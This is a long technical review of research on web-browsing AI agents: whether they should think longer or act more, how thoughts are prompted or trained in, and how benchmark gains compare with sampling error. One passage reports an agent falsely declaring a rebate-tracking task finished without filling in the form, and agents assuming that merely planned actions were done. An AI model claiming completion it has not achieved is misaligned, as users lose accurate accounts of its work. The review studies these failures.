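Describing only the predicted changes to a page beat writing out the whole predicted page by 7.5 points, or about two standard errors. Most of a new page repeats the old one, so a model that has to write it all out mostly generates text that doesn't matter. Describing the changes beat making no prediction by four points here, only about one standard error.

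The untrained predictor is the closest of these to ordinary thinking, because the model had to imagine the result of its action with no practice on the sites. Using it worked no better than making no prediction. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowledge of the particular websites, as with the plans in Plan-and-Act.

How the agent uses a prediction also matters. On WebArena's map tasks, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini the predicted result of its chosen action and let it reconsider, much as it might in a thought. Success rose from 11.6% to 13.4%, which is probably two more tasks. Using predictions to score several actions raised it to 22.3%.

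The trained model still made many mistakes. In a sample of 50 wrong predictions, 42% included things that wouldn't exist, such as products the shop didn't sell. Another 26% showed a poor grasp of how web pages work. For example, the model expected a search to succeed when the box still contained the previous search, which an agent needs to notice.

### Letting software track the changes

Software can also report page changes, leaving the agent less to work out in its thoughts. Kwon and Lee's PageDigest system divides a page into regions, such as a menu or a list of results, and shows the agent the relevant ones in full. While the agent stays on the page, the software compares the current accessibility tree with the one from when the agent arrived. It updates anything that has changed or disappeared and lists new elements separately.

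On WebArena, PageDigest raised the success rates of all four models tested by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. The average gain of 2.3 points is a little under two standard errors. GPT-5.1 improved from 45.2% to 47.5% while receiving 30% less page text. Change tracking may not be responsible for the gains, since PageDigest also selects and labels content. On WebArena-Lite, GPT-5.1 scored 48.5% without PageDigest, 50.3% with labelled regions alone and 53.9% with the full system. A version that tracked changes but selected content differently scored 46.1%. All four scores are within sampling error of each other.

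Kwon and Lee also reviewed 50 failed runs. They found no errors in the change tracking, but the model chose a poor action in 90% of the runs. Similarly, in the lock experiment, an agent with an accurate state table still often did the wrong thing. We can't tell from Kwon and Lee's study whether more thinking would have helped, because they didn't compare the same model with thinking on and off. They disabled thinking in the two open models where possible.

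Other systems also deal with outdated information. *Web$hell* (2026) describes an interface that logs every action that changes a page and saves the earlier version for the agent to reread. The agent in *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) keeps facts from earlier pages, and its software filters out facts that later changes have made outdated. Both systems keep a record outside the agent's thoughts, which should make it safer to delete old reasoning.

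Standard web benchmarks can't measure how often agents need this kind of help. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) notes that these benchmarks check whether an action was right or the task succeeded, not whether the agent acted on stale information.

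## How can thinking be added through the prompt, and should an agent think longer or act more?

The simplest way to make a web agent think is to ask for it in the prompt. When Wei and colleagues did this with o4-mini, its success rate on WebArena-Lite more than doubled. Its replies stayed the same length, but it took twice as many turns. If tokens are limited, should an agent write longer thoughts at each turn or take more turns?

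### What the thinking format asks for

The prompt in WebAgent-R1 first tells the model that it is a browsing assistant and will receive simplified HTML. It then tells the model to write its thinking as a monologue in one pair of tags and a command in another. After that, it describes the commands, gives three worked examples and ends with a dozen reminders. Two reminders ask for written notes: a line marked "# Element" that describes the chosen element, and a line marked "# Note" for information that will help answer the question.

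The examples set a low standard for a monologue. Each thought is a single "# Element" line, such as a description of the date field in the middle of the page, and none contains a plan or a reason.

To test the format, Wei and colleagues deleted it and left the rest of the prompt alone. The reminder to describe the chosen element isn't part of the instruction to think, so it probably stayed. The agents certainly wrote more than commands in both versions. A bare click takes roughly a dozen tokens, and the average reply without the format was between 43 and 139 tokens long. The changes from deleting the format to including it were:

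| Model | Success rate | Tokens per reply | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 15.9% → 36.9% | 56 → 57 | 5 → 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% → 8.5% | 43 → 39 | 7 → 11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.2% → 6.1% | 139 → 142 | 6 → 17 |

Only o4-mini's gain, at about four and a half standard errors, is clearly too large to be chance. The two small models each completed five or six more tasks, a gain of less than one and a half standard errors.

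The runs without the format may have covered fewer tasks. No whole number of successes out of 165 gives 3.2% or 15.9%, but two, three and ten successes out of 63 would give all three scores without the format. If those runs did cover 63 tasks, o4-mini's gain is still about three and a half standard errors, although a different mix of tasks could explain part of it.

Wei and colleagues don't say whether the reply length includes o4-mini's hidden reasoning. It almost certainly doesn't, because a one-line thought, the tags and a click command take up most of the 57 tokens. By comparison, the ten models that *CLASHarness* (2026) tested on desktop tasks generated 50 to 448 reasoning tokens per action. The format could therefore have changed how much o4-mini thought on each turn without changing the length in the table.

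### Why did o4-mini improve so much?

Since o4-mini reasons in both conditions, permission to reason can't explain a gain of 21 points. Something else about the format must have mattered.

The difference may have come from removing the tags. The deleted text also told the model where to put its command, and without that instruction o4-mini may have written more commands that the browser software couldn't read. Thinking and correct formatting did go together in work by Zhong and colleagues, where Qwen3's thinking versions sent fewer malformed requests. Wei and colleagues mention that untrained models often leave out required parts of a command, but they don't compare the number of such errors with and without the format. They could have separated the effect of thinking from that of formatting by keeping the answer tags and deleting only the request for a monologue.

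Another possibility is that the visible thoughts served as notes. WebAgent-R1 keeps every earlier action in the history but replaces each earlier page with a short placeholder. If the software copies only o4-mini's visible reply into that history, the model loses its hidden reasoning after each turn but keeps its visible thoughts. An agent comparing the prices of two products on different pages could then look up the first price in its notes.

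Earlier thoughts influence later actions, at least outside the browser. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* tested this on saved runs by the model Kimi-K3, sampling its next action 16 times with its old reasoning and 16 times without. Deleting the reasoning significantly shifted the choice of action in 25.0% of turns on a coding benchmark and 37.9% on a tool-use benchmark, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Deleting only passages that another model had marked as redundant lowered the figures to 3.0% and 10.5%. But o4-mini's replies were as long without the thinking format as with it, so the format can't have added much text to the history, and any benefit from the notes would have to come from their quality rather than their length.

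The clearest change in the table is that the agents stopped later. The best-sellers task takes about seven commands, so an agent that stops after five turns can't finish it.

Higher success rates explain little of the increase in turns, even though an agent that gets further into a task needs more of them. Across all tasks, o4-mini averaged five more turns, and its success rate rose by 21 points. If the newly solved tasks alone had produced the increase, each would have taken about 5 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 24 extra turns, far more than most WebArena tasks need. The agent must also have kept going for longer on many tasks that it failed either way.

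Taking more turns isn't enough by itself. Qwen2.5-3B nearly tripled its turns but solved only about five more tasks. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested this more directly with an agent that had trained on very short exercises and had learned to stop early. The researchers retrained it on the same exercises without the final "done" step. On WebArena-Lite, it then used all 40 of its allowed actions in 96% of runs, but its success rate rose only from 20.3% to 22.5%, a difference well within chance. Poor final answers don't explain the lack of improvement, because on 41 other tasks that required no answer, the agent that kept going succeeded 39.8% of the time and the one that stopped early 41.5%.

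Thinking also doesn't always make runs longer. On tasks that it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna needed about a quarter as many calls at low effort as with reasoning off. Kimi-K3 took more turns at higher effort on a coding benchmark, but about the same number on a customer-service benchmark.

The format probably changed how o4-mini judged whether it had finished, and may also have prevented some unreadable commands. Wei and colleagues could have distinguished these two effects by reporting whether each run ended with an answer, with an error or at the step limit.

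### Do other models gain from a prompt to think?

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, ran a simpler comparison with Gemma 3 12B, a general-purpose model from Google. They picked 62 WebArena tasks at random and allowed up to 30 steps for each. The agent saw an accessibility tree and a screenshot with numbered elements, along with its three most recent observations and a list of all its past actions.

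Averaged over three runs, Gemma succeeded on 14.76% of the tasks with a prompt that asked only for actions and on 23.81% with a chain-of-thought prompt. The chain-of-thought prompt suggests that the model summarise the relevant parts of the page and then list the actions it will probably need. The gain of nine percentage points is between 1.3 and 2.2 standard errors, depending on how independent we consider three runs of the same tasks to be.

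Shen and colleagues also wrote a much more demanding prompt. It told the model to summarise the page, keep a checklist of subtasks and cross off the finished ones, verify everything it had entered, consider going back, and weigh the pros and cons of several actions. With this prompt, Gemma's success rate was 23.33%, no better than with the simple one. A checklist and a verification step should help with decomposition and state tracking, so this is some evidence that asking a small model to do these things doesn't make it good at them.

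Much shorter thoughts may be enough for some decisions. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), a model had to choose the right software function from a list and fill in its arguments. Up to 32 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy by 45% relative to answering directly, and the best length was 8 to 16 tokens. With 256 tokens, it did worse than with none. A thought that names an element could help a web agent in the same way. An element's number, such as 27, is arbitrary, so writing "the Bestsellers option" first could let the model choose a target before looking up its number. This is a guess, since the experiment had no web pages and no later turns.

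Weaker models from 2024 didn't clearly benefit from prompted thoughts. Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, built Mind2Web-Live, whose 104 test tasks run on public websites. They score an agent by the key steps that any successful route must include, such as reaching a certain page or setting a certain filter. They ran three models with ReAct prompting and then without it:

| Model | Success with ReAct | Success without ReAct |
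|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.1% | 22.1% |

Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that less capable models don't benefit from such methods. The differences are too small to show that ReAct did harm, as even GPT-3.5's 5.6-point drop is only about one standard error if each figure comes from a single run. Still, GPT-3.5 probably gained less from thinking than Gemma did. On the 812 tasks of WebArena, GPT-3.5 improved by 2.3 points when it reasoned first, so both results are compatible with a small benefit.

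Their failed runs also show how old thoughts can make an agent stop too early. Sometimes an agent thought of the right action but didn't take it. On a later turn, it read that thought in its history and assumed the action was done. In another case, an agent had to track a customer's rebate on a hardware store's website. It reached the tracking form and declared the task finished without filling it in, reasoning that it had guided the user to the right place.

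A separate review of the agent's progress didn't prevent such mistakes. GPT-4 succeeded on 16.9% of 130 tasks without a review and 13.8% when a second GPT-4 call assessed each step and decided whether the task was complete. Pan and colleagues attribute this partly to overconfidence about completion, although the difference is only four tasks.

### Three ways to spend more tokens

Starting from the simple chain-of-thought prompt, Shen and colleagues tested three ways to give Gemma more computation:

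- Re-checking. When the agent gives its final answer, a message asks it to pause, look at the page again and think. It can confirm the answer, revise it or go back to work. The researchers repeated this up to several times per task with different wording.
- Forced thinking. When the agent finishes a thought, the software adds a phrase such as "Wait, let me think deeper", and the agent must continue reasoning before it acts. The researchers did this one to four times per step.
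- Voting. The agent proposes three, five or seven actions at each step, and the software carries out the most common one.

Re-checking changed the agent's decision about 25% of the time. In one case, the agent had found the right address and stopped. When asked to check, it noticed that the task was to change the address and clicked the edit button. Forced thinking changed the action only 15% of the time, and most of those changes reordered subtasks without correcting a mistake.

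The paper gives exact success rates for a single use of each method:

| Method | Success rate | Gain in tasks out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt alone | 23.81% | – |
| Forced thinking | 24.81% | 0.6 |
| Voting | 25.03% | 0.8 |
| Re-checking | 26.14% | 1.4 |
| Re-checking and forced thinking | 26.33% | 1.6 |
| Re-checking and voting | 27.36% | 2.2 |

Shen and colleagues then used each method more heavily and compared success rates at equal numbers of tokens. Re-checking reached at least 28%, forced thinking levelled off at around 26%, and voting gained the least despite using the most tokens. They conclude that an agent with a fixed budget can do better by interacting more than by reasoning longer at each step.

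The evidence for that conclusion is weak and comes from a single 12-billion-parameter model. The two-point gap between re-checking and forced thinking amounts to about one task, and even re-checking's gain over the starting prompt is about three tasks, or no more than one standard error. The paper also reports that the gains from combined methods don't add up, but re-checking and voting together gained 3.55 points, exactly the sum of their separate gains. There are too few tasks to tell whether the gains are additive.

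Re-checking also doesn't cleanly separate acting from thinking, because the message tells the agent to think again. When the agent only reviews and confirms its answer, it has used an extra turn without learning anything new from the website. Some of the gain may come from reasoning at a useful moment, just before an irreversible decision to stop. A cleaner test would give the agent more actions without asking it to reflect more.

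Repeated requests to re-check also sometimes confused the agent into replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and its success on map tasks fell. Prompting at the end of a run can't teach an agent when to explore during the run, so Shen and colleagues then trained Gemma with reinforcement learning.

The gain from re-checking may help explain o4-mini's result. It suggests that stopping later adds a few points when the agent uses the extra turns to look at the page again. o4-mini gained 21 points, so either a stronger model uses extra turns much better or later stopping was only part of the cause.

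### What a new page adds

In theory, acting should beat thinking when the agent needs information it hasn't seen yet. An agent on the shop's catalogue page can't work out January's best-selling products by reasoning, because the sales figures are in a report it has to open. Similarly, an agent won't find a better hotel by thinking longer about one it has already seen.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, put this in terms of information. Let Y be the right answer, X everything in the prompt, and Z a thought that the model writes. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much X reduces uncertainty about Y. If we treat the model's weights as fixed, it writes Z using only X and chance, so the thought adds no information about Y:

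I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X)

A new page, O, comes from outside the model and can add information:

I(Y; X, O) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; O | X)

The last term is zero if the page is irrelevant or repeats what the agent already knows, and positive otherwise. Voting has the same limit as a longer thought, because every proposed action comes from the same prompt and weights.

As Li and Shi acknowledge, these equations describe what information is available, not how well the model uses it, and models often leave much of it unused. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-system experiment, the prompt always contained what the agent needed to know about the locks, yet Qwen3-8B made far more violations when it didn't reason. Thinking helped far more there than rereading the files would have. Whether an agent should use its tokens to think or act therefore depends on why it is failing. It should act if the answer is on a page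 it hasn't opened, but more thinking may be enough if the answer is already in the prompt.

Li and Shi compared longer reasoning with repeated attempts on 15 hard programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4 and equal token budgets. Longer reasoning levelled off, and so did generating many programs and keeping the best, which stopped at 13 tasks (86.7%). When the model could run its program, see which tests failed and revise it, it solved all 15 tasks in each of three runs. That is an advantage of only two tasks and, more importantly, the tests that gave the feedback also decided the final score. A website doesn't show an agent which part of the benchmark's check it is about to fail, so extra turns should help a web agent less.

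Extra turns also use many tokens, because the agent has to read a page each time. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, measured about 96,000 tokens per WebArena-Lite task over 8 to 12 steps, mostly text that the model read. At roughly 10,000 tokens per step, one more step uses as many tokens as adding 1,000 tokens of thought to each of ten steps. Shen and colleagues also measured tokens per run, but they seem to have counted only those the model generated, which understates how many an extra turn uses. Providers usually charge less for tokens that a model reads than for those it writes, so the real price of a turn lies between the estimates from these two ways of counting.

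### Newer models with more votes or more turns

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on a strong web agent, but several experiments from 2026 cover parts of it.

Lee and colleagues tested voting on a larger scale with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. As the agent proposed more actions per step, its success rate and token use per task changed as follows:

| Proposed actions per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
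|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, voting raised success by at most 4.4 points, within about 1.5 standard errors even with three runs per setting. On the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, success fell by 7.5 points with voting, or about 2.4 standard errors. Lee and colleagues suspect that votes were split between different wordings of the same action, although they used another model to group equivalent actions before counting.

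Extra computation worked better when the model used it to reason about the options. Lee and colleagues replaced the vote with an "arbiter", another call to gpt-oss-120b that reads the current page and the proposed actions and picks one. With five proposals per step, this raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4% for about the same number of tokens. Ten arbiters voting together reached 30.7%, about eight percentage points above the ordinary agent, but used twelve times as much computation. These results suggest that spending more tokens within a step can help, though the gain can be small for the computation used.

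Additional steps look like better value in a study of add-on memory modules. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, compared a plain web agent with agents that also spend tokens on writing lessons from earlier tasks, in the form of workflows, small programs or general strategies. The plain agent could take 15 steps per task and the others 10, which gave them roughly similar budgets. They ran each set-up three times on 655 WebArena tasks. In the table, the best add-on is always the one that writes small programs:

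| Model | Plain agent, 15 steps | Tokens per task | Best add-on, 10 steps | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% | 73,600 | 41.0% | 107,300 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% | 90,200 | 29.0% | 99,800 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% | 95,500 | 40.2% | 125,800 |

The plain agent led with all three models, by 2.0 to 3.8 points. It also had shorter pages, because the researchers removed duplicate text from its accessibility trees. On WorkArena L1, it tied with the best add-on at 55.6%. None of the add-ons lengthens the thought before an action, so the study doesn't directly compare thinking with acting. It does show that five more steps can help more than a lot of written reflection on past tasks.

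Taking many steps isn't enough for an agent to succeed at long tasks. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks that each span several live websites, such as comparing the cost of a car lease with other options. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 44.5%, and took 81 steps on average. Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B averaged 86 steps but completed only 6.5% of the tasks. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much either would gain from more steps.

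A higher step limit may mainly lengthen the runs that fail. In *Search More, Think Less* (2026), a search agent's limit on BrowseComp rose from 50 steps to 300. Many failed runs continued to the new limit, while the typical successful run didn't get noticeably longer, so most of the additional tokens went to runs that failed anyway. The success rate still rose, because the agent could now answer a minority of hard questions that needed a longer search.

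More turns also leave the agent with a longer history to read. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains and found that most improved at first when allowed to interact for longer, then levelled off or got worse. In some cases, the accumulated history interfered with an agent's reasoning, and it failed a task that it had solved with a smaller interaction budget. Some such failures will occur by chance whenever researchers compare single runs.

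Better thinking can reduce the number of turns an agent needs. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) compares two 30-billion-parameter research agents, the newer of which had additional training in planning, reasoning and summarising. Across five benchmarks, the newer agent performed 16.7% better on average with about 43% fewer rounds of interaction. The training may also have improved other abilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better thinking, but it does show that longer runs aren't necessarily better.

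Thinking also helps when the number of turns can't grow. In the desktop tests of *CLASHarness*, agents had at most 20 steps. Moving from low to high reasoning effort significantly improved five of ten models, made no clear difference to four and hurt one, which got stuck in repetitive reasoning and ran out of steps. Developers can get some idea of whether an agent needs more turns or more thought by looking at how failed runs end. Runs that make steady progress until they hit the limit need more turns. If an agent stops early with a wrong answer while the right one is on the page, it's better to try more thought or a request to check again.

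## How can thinking be trained into a web agent?

Training can teach an agent which thoughts lead to success on a website, which a prompt to think can't do. The agent can imitate recorded runs that include thoughts, or it can practise on tasks and learn from the attempts that succeed. Agents usually learn more from recordings with complete thoughts than from recordings without them. It is less clear whether long thoughts still help after practice.

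### Imitating recorded runs

Behaviour cloning trains a model to reproduce what an expert did. Each example pairs an action a with h, the history up to that point, which includes the current page. The loss is

L_BC = −E[log π(a | h)]

where E averages over the examples. If the model gives the expert's click on Reports a probability of 0.5, that example adds 0.69 to the average. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

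When the example also contains a thought z, the model has to reproduce both:

−log π(z, a | h) = −log π(z | h) − log π(a | h, z)

Every token adds to this loss. A click command takes about a dozen tokens and a long thought takes a hundred or more, so the model is mostly trained to reproduce the wording of the thought. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that cloning therefore "over-penalizes reasoning diversity". A different thought still raises the loss when it leads to the same correct click.

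The demonstrations for WebArena-Lite come from scripts that researchers wrote for each kind of task. A script has no reasoning to record, so each action comes with only a short remark, such as a description of the link it clicks. An agent that imitates these examples learns to write one line before each command. When Wei and colleagues compare standard cloning with long-thought cloning, both agents therefore write thoughts, but the standard agent's are shorter.

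The long thoughts are explanations that QwQ-32B wrote after being given the expert's next action. They can therefore go straight to that action and treat everything else on the page as a distraction.

The agent trained on them writes the same way. Before clicking Bestsellers, it writes a thought that includes the headings "Ruling Out Distractors" and "Next Step Justification". It predicts that it can read off January's top three products once the report loads, but doesn't mention that it will have to set the dates first.

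Agents trained this way are less likely to make things up, as the agents trained on WebCoT's look-ahead plans did, because QwQ-32B was given only the next action and not the pages that followed.

### Do thoughts make better training data?

After cloning, the agent with long thoughts succeeded on 24.5% of the WebArena-Lite tasks and the one with short thoughts on 20.0%. The difference is seven or eight tasks out of 165, or about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

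*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) provides better evidence. The researchers trained a web agent on runs by a stronger "teacher" model, which had written its own thoughts during the runs. They then repeated the training with the thoughts shortened or removed:

| Thoughts in the training data | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|
| Complete, averaging 1,011 characters per block | 41.5% |
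| Removed | 33.6% |
| Cut off after 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Cut off after 250 characters | 26.8% |

If these scores cover all 812 WebArena tasks, complete thoughts beat no thoughts by more than three standard errors, and thoughts cut off at 250 characters did worse than none by about three. The paper's explanation is that the agent learned to stop in the middle of a thought. If the teacher describes the page before deciding what to do, cutting the text would remove the decision. The result applies to truncated thoughts, not to short complete ones, such as a single line naming the right link.

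Giving the teacher a larger thinking budget sharply lowered the student's success rate, to 24.4%. The teacher's visible thoughts were no longer than before. The researchers suspect that the teacher did more hidden reasoning and wrote only a summary, which gave the student less to learn from. They didn't test this directly, but if they're right, it would be a problem for anyone who wants to copy reasoning from a model that hides it.

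### OpenCUA: thoughts about mistakes

The most detailed experiments on what the thoughts should contain used desktop software. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, recorded people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers, and kept runs in which the person had made mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the thoughts in two stages:

- As a "reflector", it compared the screenshots before and after each action and judged whether the step was right. The agent didn't train on steps that were wrong or unnecessary.
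- As a "generator", it wrote a thought for each remaining step that could recall earlier events, point out a previous mistake and plan what to do next. It knew the recorded action and saw a red marker where the person had clicked.

These thoughts are also written after the fact, but they show the agent how to recover from an error, which demonstrations without mistakes can't do.

The researchers also prepared three versions of the text for each step. The shortest has one line describing the action, the middle one adds the thought, and the longest also describes the screen. They tested their agents on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks:

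| What changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Training: simpler thoughts → reflective thoughts | 11.5% → 15.3% |
| Training: middle version only → all three versions | 13.1% → 18.5% |
| Writing at test time: action line / with thought / with thought and description | 16.9% / 18.5% / 17.6% |

Reflective thoughts helped the agent complete 14 more tasks, about 1.5 standard errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues conjecture that better error correction explains this. Mixing the three versions helped it complete 20 more tasks, or two standard errors. The researchers had expected the mixture to strengthen the links between what is on the screen, the thought and the action.

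The test-time results suggest that an agent can benefit from training on thoughts even if it doesn't write them at test time. When the agent wrote only the action line, it succeeded on 16.9% of tasks, six tasks fewer than when it also wrote a thought. An agent trained on recorded actions without reasoning succeeded on 4.4%. The full method also used more screenshots and other kinds of data, so the thoughts don't account for all of that difference. Earlier work with simpler thoughts found that agents did better at test time when they wrote only the action line.

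### Learning from groups of attempts

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no recorded thoughts. The agent tries a task, and training makes the text from successful attempts more likely. Wei and colleagues adapted an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to tasks with many turns. It works as follows:

1. Several separate browsers open on the same starting page, and the agent attempts the same task in each.
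2. The benchmark's checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others.

If one of four attempts at the best-sellers task succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

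Every thought and command in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If the agent clicked Reports in all four attempts, the effects on that click roughly cancel, because 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0. Training therefore mainly affects choices that differ between attempts, such as whether the agent set the dates. It also misplaces some credit, making sensible thoughts in failed attempts less likely and pointless detours in successful ones more likely. These errors should partly average out over many groups.

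The full loss for a group of G attempts is

L = −(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|τᵢ|) Σⱼ (1/|aᵢⱼ|) Σₜ [Ãᵢⱼₜ − β·D_KL]

where |τᵢ| is the number of turns in attempt i and |aᵢⱼ| is the number of tokens in its j-th reply. The adjusted advantage is

Ã = min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, the loss stops rewarding further change once the probability has moved about 20% in the desired direction, which prevents large jumps. The D_KL term penalises the agent for drifting from a reference model, but its weight, β, is only 0.001.

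### Why a weak agent learns little

If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then provides no information about what to do better. Before any training, Qwen2.5-3B succeeded on 6.1% of tasks. If all tasks were equally hard for it, the chance that a group of eight attempts would fail entirely is

(1 − 0.061)⁸ ≈ 0.60

At the 20% success rate the model had after standard cloning, the chance that all eight attempts at a task fail would be 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which increases the share of groups in which every attempt fails. For example, the untrained model solved none of the map tasks in the test, so it would probably have learned nothing from similar practice tasks.

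This can't fully explain why the untrained model failed to improve, because about 40% of the groups would still contain a success under the same assumption. The model's incomplete commands may also have contributed, as Wei and colleagues suggest. Its successes may have come from a small set of easy tasks, or from chance.

### Three starting points for RL

To see what preparation an agent needs, Wei and colleagues ran RL on Qwen2.5-3B from three starting points:

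| Training before RL | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | Slightly lower | None |
| Cloning with one-line thoughts | 20.0% | 33.9% | 13.9 |
| Cloning with long thoughts | 24.5% | 30.3% | 5.8 |

The agent with one-line thoughts improved by almost three standard errors and overtook the one with long thoughts, but its final lead was only six tasks, or 0.7 standard errors. Its gain was 8.1 points larger than the other agent's, with a standard error of about 6.9. If RL helped both agents equally, we would still see a gap at least that large about one time in four, so the experiment doesn't establish that long thoughts make RL less effective.

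If the effect is real, there are several possible reasons. Wei and colleagues propose that cloning long thoughts teaches "deterministic reasoning patterns", which leave the agent less room to explore. This would matter a lot in GRPO, which learns from differences between attempts at the same task. For example, two agents could both have an average success rate of 25%. If the first has a 25% chance on every task, about 90% of its groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures. If the second always solves the same quarter of tasks and always fails the rest, none of its groups will contain both, so it can't learn from them.

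Counting the groups with mixed results would test this explanation. The published comparison covers success rates, reply lengths and numbers of turns, but not how much each agent's attempts varied. Judging by success rates alone, the agent with long thoughts should have started with slightly more of these groups with mixed results, because it failed less often.

Other explanations don't involve exploration:

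- **Less room to improve.** Both agents have the same size and practised on the same 647 tasks. If that training tends to end at a success rate of around one third, the agent that starts higher will gain less.
- **Diluted credit.** The loss gives each turn in an attempt the same total weight, however long the reply. If it covers the whole reply, a 12-token command gets about a quarter of the weight in a 45-token reply but only 5% in a 250-token one. The rest goes to the thought, and much of its wording probably has no effect on the action.
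- **Crowded prompts.** The agents could process at most 16,384 tokens at once. Long thoughts from earlier turns may have left too little space for the current page.
- **Borrowed reasoning.** A 3-billion-parameter model may learn to imitate the style of QwQ-32B's explanations without being able to reason that way.

### Other evidence on long thoughts and RL

In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment. They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B on tasks from live websites and tested them on 1,167 tasks from sites that weren't in the training data. Before RL, the Thinking version completed 28.2% of the test tasks and the Instruct version 26.2%, a gap of about one standard error. The Thinking version's replies were about twice as long, at 2,139 characters against 1,088. During RL, the Instruct version overtook the Thinking version.

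Bai and colleagues didn't first train either version to imitate explanations written after the fact, so this pattern can occur without that training. Diluted credit could still be a cause, because their version of RL trains the agent to reproduce its own successful attempts, including the thoughts, and longer thoughts take up more of the loss. They made later improvements only to the Instruct version, partly because it was cheaper to train, and eventually raised its success rate to 42.9%.

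*UI-Mate* (2026), which trained agents to use graphical interfaces, provides more direct evidence about exploration. Keeping earlier thoughts in the prompt consistently improved the results of fully trained agents. Including them during cloning as well added about 2.85 points on long tasks across several applications, but almost nothing on short ones. Keeping them during RL, however, lowered the final scores. The agent became confident sooner, and its policy entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, fell faster. This fits Wei and colleagues' hypothesis, although the experiment changed whether the agent kept old thoughts, not how long they were.

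A shorter record may avoid this problem. Bai and colleagues asked their agent to write an updated memory at every step instead of relying on the full history. Before RL, the memory prompt offered no benefit, scoring 26.2% against 27.4% for Alibaba's official prompt. After RL, the agent with the memory did much better. An agent may need practice to learn which facts to write down.

Another way to protect variety is to judge only the actions. In PRO-CUA, the agent visits live websites and saves the pages it sees. It then writes several thought-action pairs for each page. A judge model scores each action 1 or 0, and GRPO compares the pairs written for the same page. Any thought that leads to a useful action can earn a reward, even if no expert would have written it.

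He et al. tested this with Qwen3-VL-4B on WebVoyager. The untrained model scored 27.5%, and cloning its own successful runs raised that to 29.7%. RL with a reward for matching the actions in successful runs reached 34.7%. With the judge, which also let the agent learn from failed runs, the score rose to 42.4%. The five-point difference between cloning and action-matching RL is more relevant to the argument about thoughts, because both methods used only successful runs.

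Those results don't show that varied reasoning was the cause. RL also lowers the probability of bad actions, which cloning can't do, and the researchers didn't measure how varied the thoughts were. RL's advantage over cloning was also inconsistent. On Mind2Web-Live, where the scores are consistent with a set of 72 tasks, RL with the matching reward solved one more task than cloning at each model size, 4B and 8B.

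The closest evidence comparing RL-trained agents with and without written thoughts comes from phone apps. *WM-R1* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to consult a simulator that predicts the results of its actions. Removing the thoughts lowered the agent's success rate on the AndroidWorld benchmark from 39.8% to 34.6%, a larger drop than from removing any other part of the method. But the agent used its thoughts to weigh the simulator's predictions, so removing the thoughts also removed much of the simulator's benefit.

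### Lengthening the attempts during training

RL can also teach an agent when to keep exploring, which Shen and colleagues couldn't achieve by prompting Gemma 3 12B. They used filtered behaviour cloning, which is simpler than GRPO. The agent attempts many tasks, and they discard the failed attempts and train it to reproduce the successful ones.

The first experiment varied h, the maximum number of turns per attempt, on WebArena. With a limit of 5, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and in tests it often stopped too early with plenty of turns left. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly. Some successful attempts included going back or clicking random links, and at first the agent copied those actions as if they had caused the success.

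Their solution is a curriculum that starts with short attempts and raises the limit in each round i of training. They tried two schedules:

- Additive: hᵢ = min(h_min + i, h_max)
- Multiplicative: hᵢ = min(h_min × i, h_max)

With a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30, the multiplicative schedule raises the limit from 10 to 20 to 30, then keeps it there. It scored 32.25% after ten rounds, compared with 29.50% for the additive schedule, a difference of less than two of the 62 test tasks. The additive schedule had also only reached a limit of 20 by then, so the test doesn't show which pace is better for reaching 30.

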